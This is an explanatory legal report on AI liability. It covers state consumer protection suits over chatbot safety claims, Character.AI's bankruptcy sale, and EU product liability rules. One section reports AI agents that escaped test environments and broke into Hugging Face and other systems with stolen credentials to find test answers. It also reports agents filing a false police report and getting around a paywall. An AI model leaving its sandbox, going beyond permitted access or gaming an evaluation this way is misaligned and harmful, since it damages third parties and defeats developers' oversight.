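Consumer protection law lets a state sue a company for misleading statements about a chatbot's safety without proving that the chatbot caused a death. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, although its own tests have found that the safeguards fail in long conversations, and a teenager dies by suicide after such a conversation. His parents have to prove that the chatbot caused his death. The state has to prove that the company's assurance was likely to mislead parents about something important to them, which would be true even if he had lived, and it can use his death as evidence that the assurance was false.

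| | Family's product liability suit | State's consumer protection suit |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged wrong | Defective design or missing warning | Misleading statement about safety |
| Must the claimant prove that the chatbot caused a death? | Yes | Usually not, if it seeks a civil penalty |
| Speech in dispute | The chatbot's answers | The company's own marketing |
| Who receives the money | The family | Normally the state |

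The change of focus also weakens the free-speech defence, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But a state that alleges deception must point to a specific promise, and OpenAI could argue that general statements about caring about safety are too vague to mislead anyone. A company that promised nothing would be even harder to sue for deception, even if its chatbot were more dangerous. A state might instead argue that releasing the chatbot was unfair.

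Stan puts the potential penalties in Florida's case in the billions of dollars. The state's consumer protection act allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If 200,000 parents in Florida read one misleading web page, the maximum would be $10,000 for a single violation, or $2 billion if the court counted each reader.

Any penalty would go into Florida's general funds. The act expressly excludes claims for personal injury or death, so bereaved families must sue for compensation themselves. They could still benefit if the state's investigation uncovers internal documents, or if a court orders OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

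### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with debts of more than $50 million. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

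A defendant that once had money can become unable to pay damages. Google had agreed to the $2.7 billion deal little more than two years earlier. Much of that money reportedly went to the start-up's shareholders, and Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Anyone who wins damages from Character Technologies now has a claim on whatever the bankruptcy sale raises.

At an auction in early December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won certain legal claims belonging to Character.AI and a licence to some of its technology for $20 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

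The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November also requires the court to find that the buyer is not liable for users' earlier conversations. Bankruptcy law allows such terms because buyers pay more for a business without old liabilities, which leaves more money for creditors. But families with existing claims then can't pursue the new owner, even though the same app is still running.

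The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash. Suppose legal costs and secured lenders take $15 million, leaving about $30 million. If ordinary debts come to $50 million and successful injury claims to another $50 million, each creditor receives 30 cents on the dollar. A family with a $10 million judgment would get $3 million, unless the company has insurance that covers the claim. States would probably collect even less on their penalties, because compensation generally comes before fines and punitive damages in a liquidation.

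Conway's ruling on Google could matter most here. If a supplier that took a substantial part in building a defective chatbot can be liable for the harm, a claimant may be able to collect from a solvent company after the developer has failed. Otherwise a large company could leave the riskiest products to start-ups, license the technology that succeeds and pay nothing for any injuries.

### The dispute over users' chats

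Smirks and Pangs's purchase includes users' conversations. The News International reports that Character.AI has about 21 million US accounts, more than two million of them belonging to minors. A Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised a tester that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me", according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

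Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected to the sale, arguing that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises. An early draft of the sale contract included none of nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C. had set for users' data, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). In the version signed on November 16, Character Technologies made assurances about users' consent and age checks, but those assurances expire when the sale closes. The contract also requires the court to let the chats move to the buyer without asking users again.

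The company replies that it is not selling information to a data broker, and that chats have to move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and characters. It also says the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data. The company can exclude those accounts only if it knows which users are under 18, and Garcia's complaint was partly that the app had not checked.

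Excluding children's chats from the sale would not remove what the models may have learned from them. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character Technologies used personal and emotional disclosures from minors to improve its model and concealed this. The states have asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing the FTC's deletion orders against Everalbum and WW. Jones wants the judge to pause the sale until he knows how the company built the models. Finding out may be feasible, because the company told the buyer that it keeps records of where each model's training data came from. Jones notes that it is unresolved whether that data includes Sewell's conversations.

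The states' request could leave less money for people with claims against the company. The models are probably among its most valuable assets, and Smirks and Pangs might lower its bid or withdraw without them. Families would then receive less compensation so that the buyer could not profit from private conversations, possibly including their own children's.

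## AI agents that enter other people's computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar intrusions. Nothing suggests that anyone at these companies chose the targets, so laws against intentional hacking are hard to apply. By early December there were no known criminal charges, and no known lawsuit from any organisation whose systems the agents had entered.

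### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and said it had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. An unreleased research model carried out much of the activity. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the models had instructions to hack but not to break into another company's servers. They targeted Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers.

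The attack lasted about two and a half days, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Anthropic disclosed four intrusions between July 30 and September 9. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Meta also blamed a misconfiguration for its model's attack on another company, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to Tucker's Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

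California alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations about intrusions by its agents, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. Some incidents did not involve a break-in. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits cite news reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report and that another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

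No public estimate of Hugging Face's financial loss was available by early December. The agents obtained confidential information from the company, which presumably also had to pay for an investigation and repairs.

### Who has sued

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first of three known suits over the intrusions. All three are in California's state courts, and none of the plaintiffs is seeking compensation.

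| Claimant | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Main legal grounds | What the claimant wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | September | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based partly on the state's computer-crime law | Injunction |
| Four nonprofits | November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Injunction |
| State of California | November | OpenAI | Public nuisance and misleading statements | Injunction, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation |

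LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST sued because Hugging Face was not acting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Under California's computer-crime law, only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

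A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, so LASST may well meet this requirement. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California can sue OpenAI for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, without having suffered a loss itself. California courts used this claim to make paint companies help pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to the marketing of opioids. California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in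 testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, but it would be far larger if the court counted every misled user. OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

Other states have started investigating. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena. The FBI had not announced an investigation by late September.

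### Whose intent counts?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. If an OpenAI engineer had told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, the engineer's intent would have met the Act's intent requirement. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to do this.

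A prosecutor might look for intent in the agents themselves. LASST quotes a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. If an employee had written this, it would be strong evidence against the company, because courts can attribute to a company the intent of someone who commits a crime on its behalf. But an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, only the people behind the program can have the required intent.

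LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the agents' access to Hugging Face's servers "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The Supreme Court's usual test for wilful blindness requires someone to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI saw models leaving the test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That suggests OpenAI knew of a risk, but a company that fails to follow up a warning may be careless rather than wilfully blind. LASST would have a much stronger case if OpenAI had known that the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers and had let them continue.

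Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. The federal hacking law punishes people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer, so prosecutors would have to prove more than recklessness. A victim who sues under the same law also has to prove intentional access, and the law doesn't allow suits over negligently designed software. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the law to the operators of AI agents, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

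California's computer-crime law is somewhat broader because it also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot blame the agents, but LASST must still prove that someone at OpenAI had the necessary knowledge. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would judge companies against objective standards of conduct instead, so plaintiffs would not have to prove a state of mind.

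### The Air Canada chatbot

Companies are easier to hold responsible for statements than for intent. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. But according to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

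In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

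Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but not that anyone there meant to mislead him or knew what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada had also put the chatbot on its site to answer customers on its behalf, whereas OpenAI never presented its agents' break-in to Hugging Face as done on its behalf. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would help someone who relied on an AI agent's promise about a price or a refund much more than it would help the victim of a hack.

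### Negligence and purely financial loss

A negligence claim does not require intent, but Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

There is good evidence for a claim that OpenAI took too few precautions. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the attack. OpenAI could reply that testing dangerous abilities before release is itself a precaution, and that a test with every safeguard switched on would not have measured those abilities.

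The kind of loss is a bigger obstacle, because courts often refuse compensation in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost customers because thousands of residents had moved out. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. Judges worry that without this limit, one careless act could make a company liable to an almost endless number of people.

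Suppose an agent escapes from a test and corrupts files at a web-hosting company, taking down 2,000 online shops for a day. The host spends $600,000 on repairs, and each shop loses $1,500 in sales, or $3 million in total. If the shops own none of the corrupted files, their negligence claims would probably fail, leaving five-sixths of the loss uncompensated. The host has a better chance if the court treats corrupted files as damaged property, but courts disagree about whether they are. If the agent only copied files, even the host might recover nothing.

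The federal hacking law allows compensation for repair costs and for revenue lost during an outage, so a victim who can prove intent may recover losses that negligence law often excludes. Moffatt's loss was also purely financial, but courts make an exception for some people who reasonably rely on a careless statement, and Hugging Face did not rely on anything the agents told it.

### Contract, privacy and copyright

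Contract law binds only the parties to an agreement. Hugging Face can enforce its terms of use against its account holders, but the agents got in with stolen credentials. An employee whose records an agent copied from her employer has no contract with the developer.

Privacy law may apply because some agents reached personal data, but it often holds the organisation they entered responsible. After certain data breaches, California lets people claim statutory damages from the business that failed to protect their information. This right covers details such as Social Security numbers, but not a name, birth date and address alone. Under the GDPR, a European employee could argue that the agent's developer had used her data unlawfully. The developer might reply that it never decided to collect her data, which would again raise the question of whether the agent's actions can be attributed to it.

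An agent may infringe copyright by copying a private dataset, but copyright protects little of what is in staff lists or test answers. Trade secret law fits better because it can make a company liable even if the company only had reason to know that it had obtained a secret improperly.

### Tests, customers and criminals

The developer is the most obvious defendant when its own test goes wrong, because it chose the model, the safeguards and the test environment. A contractor that set up the environment badly could share liability. Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, since OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone. The main unsettled questions are whether anyone had the intent that hacking law requires and whether a developer has a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss.

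Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies' position to that of someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The owner of a wild animal is generally liable for injuries it causes even if the cage was locked, but courts have not extended that rule to AI agents.

Responsibility is more divided if a customer deploys the agent. For example, a retailer might tell an agent to find out what its competitors will charge next month, and the agent might break into a rival's system to read an unpublished price list. If the retailer's manager asked for this, or knew that the agent had done it before, the rival could probably prove intent. If the manager only asked for a price forecast, the rival would have to argue that the retailer supervised the agent carelessly, and the rival's lost sales would be a purely financial harm. The law is unsettled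 on how closely a careful customer must watch an agent marketed as needing little supervision.

The rival might also sue the developer, claiming that the agent lacked a basic safeguard. The developer's contract with the retailer may limit what the retailer can recover, but it does not bind the rival. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers a similar chain, in which a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model. She thinks the local deployer's liability is clearer than the foreign developer's, which remains unsettled.

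Hacking law works best when a criminal uses an agent to break into a company, because the criminal has the intent the law requires. The White House has ordered prosecutors to pursue people who use AI this way. If the criminal can't pay damages, the victim may sue the developer instead. The developer would argue that the crime was an intervening cause. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the law should not punish people who "created something lawfully" that a criminal then altered. A victim would have a better claim if the developer knew that a particular account was being used to attack others and left it open. It is less clear whether a developer is negligent merely because its safeguards were easy to get around.

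### Do public warnings help prove foreseeability?

California is using OpenAI's past warnings about the dangers of AI against the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". That only partly answers the state's argument, because negligence generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it would occur.

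VandeHei and Allen expect defence lawyers to argue that the warnings show care, since the companies described the dangers and worked to reduce them. This argument has some force when a company can show that it took precautions in response to the danger it described. But a warning alone does little to protect a stranger. In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings about errors helped its defence because the journalist using ChatGPT had seen them and could check the answer. The warnings on OpenAI's blog gave Hugging Face no way to avoid the attack.

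General warnings are also limited evidence of carelessness. A chief executive's remark that AI could enable cyberattacks shows that the company knew about a type of risk, but not what precaution it should have taken. The May incident, in which models left OpenAI's test environment, is better evidence because it showed that a particular barrier had failed. OpenAI's assurances could hurt it more than its warnings, because assurances can support a claim for deception as well as one for carelessness. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests.

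VandeHei and Allen predict that company lawyers will press executives to be less candid, since the most honest companies create the most evidence against themselves. Courts already try to avoid discouraging repairs in a similar way. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. No equivalent rule protects warnings given before an accident, and many courts do not extend the repair rule to a company's own report on what went wrong. However, California's SB 53 requires some disclosures, and a company that wrote nothing down would find it harder to persuade a jury that it had taken care.

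## Europe's withdrawn AI Liability Directive and its new product liability rules

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to help people harmed by AI obtain compensation. It withdrew one, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The other, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024 and covers products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026. It will help someone whose illness a chatbot made worse, but not someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system.

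### The two-part plan of 2022

A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. The Product Liability Directive covers strict liability for defective products. The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault, such as negligence, which work differently in each of the 27 member states. It was broader in that it would have covered any kind of loss that national law compensates and allowed companies as well as individuals to use it.

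The Commission was mainly worried about the opacity of AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to clear chest scans without a doctor looking at them, and the tool misses a tumour. The patient may be able to prove that the developer trained the tool on poor data, but she will find it much harder to prove that the data caused this mistake.

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped claimants in two ways. First, a court could have ordered a developer or deployer to disclose evidence about a system the AI Act classes as "high-risk", which includes many medical and hiring systems. People still deciding whether to sue could also have sought an order if the company had refused their request for the evidence and they had enough facts to make their claim plausible. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken the duty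 the evidence concerned.

The second was a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true unless the defendant disproves it. The court would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's output, under three conditions:

1. The defendant broke a duty of care whose direct purpose was to prevent this kind of damage.
2. The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
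3. The output, or the system's failure to produce one, caused the damage.

The patient would still have had to prove that the developer's data did not meet a legal standard and that the missed tumour made her condition worse. The presumption would have covered only the link between the data and the mistake. It would not have helped her if the developer had only failed to file paperwork, since that could hardly have changed how the tool read a scan.

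A claimant suing the developer of a high-risk system also had to prove a breach of one of several listed duties in the AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. She would have lost the presumption if the developer showed that she could reasonably obtain the evidence herself. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the judge found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

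The proposal also excluded harm that followed from a human decision when the AI system had only given information or advice. If a radiologist had read the scan and agreed with the tool, the patient would probably have received no help from the directive. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone calls this a serious weakness because people often follow an AI recommendation without checking it properly. She thinks courts could have narrowed the exclusion by following an EU ruling on credit scores, in which the court considered how heavily the decision-maker had relied on the score.

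### Why the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive

On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the proposal that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's technology rules at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks that American pressure may have played a part, but that the proposal was already in trouble.

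The Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, Axel Voss, the centre-right German member in charge of the proposal, worried that it overlapped with the new product liability rules but thought those rules left enough gaps to justify going ahead. The Parliament's research service recommended in 2024 that the directive also cover general-purpose AI. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported that the service saw the proposal as a way to deal with harms such as discrimination and hate speech.

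*The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg and AI Liability*, from the law firm Reed Smith, argues that ordinary civil law and the revised product rules should be enough without the AI Liability Directive. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to Briefly's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*.

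Virkkunen's argument has some merit, since the proposal would have left each country's definitions of fault and damage unchanged. But withdrawing it also leaves those differences in place, and in 2022 the Commission had predicted that member states would write their own AI liability rules if the EU did not act. Frattone concludes that victims lost more than businesses did, because companies would have needed advice on each country's law in any case. Victims probably lost less than the proposal's title suggests, because they would have had to meet many conditions to benefit from it.

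The debate has since reopened. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member of the Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach in an October 2026 interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Recent incidents with AI agents partly prompted the interview. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist groups that support the Commission's president disagree about bringing liability rules back. A Green member complained about harmful AI being called innovative, comparing it to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

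### Who is liable under the new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. It counts software as a product, whether the software runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. This leaves European courts with much less uncertainty than American courts about whether a chatbot is a product.

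It remains somewhat unclear whether the new rules cover bad advice from a chatbot, because the preamble says that "information" is not a product and gives e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its system's bad advice is like that column. The claimant could reply that she is challenging the design of a system that produces such advice, and that the preamble says software may cause damage "through its execution".

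Several companies may be liable for the same product. A business that sells someone else's AI system under its own name counts as a manufacturer. So does one that substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. The maker of a defective component is also liable. If a small company builds a therapy app on a large developer's model and the model is defective, an injured user can claim the full amount from either company. This could matter a great deal if the small company files for bankruptcy, as Character Technologies did in October 2026.

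When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. If there is neither, she may be able to sue a company that warehouses and ships the product, but no such company is involved when software is supplied over the internet. A distributor is liable if it fails to name a responsible European company, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

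The new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a free model online is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or takes users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Such a model may not qualify as open source if its licence restricts how people can use it.

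### Defects, disclosure and presumptions

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse, and the needs of its intended users. They must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can behave unexpectedly should remain liable for its harmful behaviour.

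Under the new product liability rules, a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, so OpenAI's warnings about errors, which helped it defeat a defamation claim in *Walters*, would carry less weight. However, a company's later release of a safer version does not on its own prove that the earlier one was defective.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but she gets more help than the AI Liability Directive would have given her. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in cases about any type of product, not only high-risk AI systems. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, and may require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence.

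| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| The product was defective | It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use |
| The defect caused the damage | The damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes |
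| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

The last row is the main way the rules address opacity. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. She does not have to explain which features of the system make her case difficult. The defendant can still dispute that the case is difficult and rebut any of the presumptions.

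### Defences and deadlines

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that changes its chatbot every few weeks therefore remains liable for defects those changes introduce.

The most important remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to run a well-known test. But the defence might succeed if a model had a dangerous tendency that no existing method could detect. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product if they can show a public interest in doing so.

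A third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, even if a hacker exploited a flaw in the product, but the victim's own carelessness can reduce it. Companies can't limit their liability to the victim by contract, and national law can't cap it. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to sue normally ends ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

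### What damage counts

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Distress that is not a medically recognised injury |
| Damage to a person's property, even if they also use it for work | Damage to the product itself or to property used only for work |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Leaked data, and data used even partly for work |
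| Financial loss that results from any of these, and pain and suffering if national law allows it | Pure economic loss |
| | Discrimination, invasion of privacy and injury to reputation |

Only individuals can claim under the new product liability directive, so a company could not use it to recover the cost of repairing servers that an AI agent had broken into. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly points out that businesses selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault if an agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

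### Which countries are ready

Member states had until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Austria was almost certain to miss the deadline. Consultation on its draft law closed on November 12, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. It is unclear how many other countries were ready.

Delay matters because people generally cannot rely directly on a directive when suing a private company. Until Austria passes its law, a claimant there would have to use the older rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

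Products released on or before December 9 stay under the 1985 directive. A chatbot launched in 2024 could still come under the new rules later, because an update that substantially changes its purpose or risks counts as a new release. Companies and victims are likely to argue about whether replacing a chatbot's underlying model is a substantial change.

### An example: the chatbot and the teacher

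Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder talks every night to a wellness chatbot released in 2027. Its replies affirm her growing belief that she has a special mission, and she becomes severely manic. She spends three weeks in hospital, loses €6,000 in pay and pays €2,000 for treatment.

The AI Liability Directive would have done little to help her. A wellness chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, so she would have had no right to disclosure. She would have had to prove that the company broke a duty of care, and could have used the presumption only if the judge found the link between that breach and the chatbot's answers excessively difficult to prove. If the chatbot had instead told her to stop taking her medicine and she had done so, the company could have argued that she made the decision and the AI only gave advice.

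Under the Product Liability Directive, she does not need to prove carelessness. Mania is a medically recognised condition, and people with mental illness are foreseeable users of a wellness chatbot. With her conversations and a psychiatrist's opinion, she could make her claim plausible and ask for the company's safety tests and earlier complaints. If the company withheld them, the court would presume a defect. If it disclosed them and they were too technical to settle the matter, she would only need to show that a defect was likely and was a likely cause of her illness.

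She could recover the €8,000, plus compensation for her suffering if national law allows it. She might also recover money she spent while manic, if the court accepts that her illness caused that loss. A healthy user who lost the same sum by following the chatbot's investment tip would recover nothing under the directive.

She could still lose on causation, since people with bipolar disorder also become manic without chatbots. The directive doesn't put a percentage on "likely". The preamble contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require, so that standard should be easier to meet. But if a court takes "likely" to mean more than 50%, statistics showing that chatbots cause a third of such episodes would not be enough on their own.

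### An example: the hiring system and the accountant

Suppose an accountant applies for a job that pays €45,000 a year. The employer's AI system gives her a low score because she spent two years caring for her children, and the employer rejects her without anyone reading her application. She is out of work for another five months and loses €18,750 in pay.

The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or pure economic loss, such as her lost pay. She could use it only if the rejection had caused a medically recognised psychological injury, which would be unusual.

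The AI Liability Directive would have helped her more. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* used discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have made simpler. Because hiring systems are generally high-risk, she could have sought evidence from the employer and the developer before suing. If the developer had trained the system on data that broke the AI Act's standards, the court could have presumed that this led to her low score. She would still have had to prove that she missed out on the job because of the score, which is difficult if 200 people applied. She would also have needed a national law that made the developer pay for her kind of loss, because the directive would not have created a new right to damages.

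| | Teacher | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure under the AI Liability Directive | Probably not | Yes |
| Presumption under the AI Liability Directive | Only if proof was excessively difficult | Yes, if she proved a breach of a listed duty |
| Claim under the Product Liability Directive | Yes | No |
| Other law she can use | National negligence law | Equality and data protection law |

Equality law is now her best option. Penalising career breaks for childcare may be indirect sex discrimination, because more women than men take them. She doesn't have to show that the employer was careless, and once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Finding those facts is difficult. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to know whom the employer hired, although a refusal to give any information can count against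 the employer.

The GDPR may help her, since it gives people the right to get information about fully automated decisions and to challenge them. It may be her only realistic option if the system misread a date on her CV rather than discriminating against her.

### The proposal for strict liability

In July 2025, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, the Parliament published a study it had commissioned from an Italian law professor. The study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems across the EU. Bertolini considered withdrawing the AI Liability Directive a mistake, but thought adopting it unchanged would be worse, because a weak directive would block a better one.

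Bertolini also criticizes the Product Liability Directive. Few people sued under the 1985 version and fewer won, and he sees no evidence that it made companies invest more in safety. He expects the revised version to remain a minor source of compensation because victims still have to establish a defect.

Under his plan, the victim would not have to show a defect or fault. She would claim from the company that provided the system under its name or the one that used it professionally, depending on which she had dealt with. That company could escape liability only in exceptional circumstances beyond its control, or perhaps if the victim had been totally reckless. The plan would not cap damages, whereas a 2020 proposal by the Parliament would have limited compensation for death or injury to €2 million.

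The company that paid could then recover the money from whoever was responsible for the fault. Suppose a defective system costs 400 customers €500 each. Few of them would sue its developer over €500, but a deployer that had paid out €200,000 would have good reason to. The deployer could also buy insurance and spread the cost through its prices.

Most businesses that answered the Commission's consultation before 2022 considered strict liability disproportionate. Frattone objects to imposing it on everyone who uses a high-risk system, including people with no technical expertise. Bertolini's plan partly avoids this problem because it excludes private users, but a small clinic could still be liable for a tool it could not check.

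Bertolini accepts the "high-risk" category mainly because EU law already uses it. He thinks the AI Act's list reflects political choices more than measured danger, and that it can classify one industrial robot as high-risk but not another similar one. Developers can also assess for themselves that some systems are not high-risk, and he recommends an official check on those assessments.

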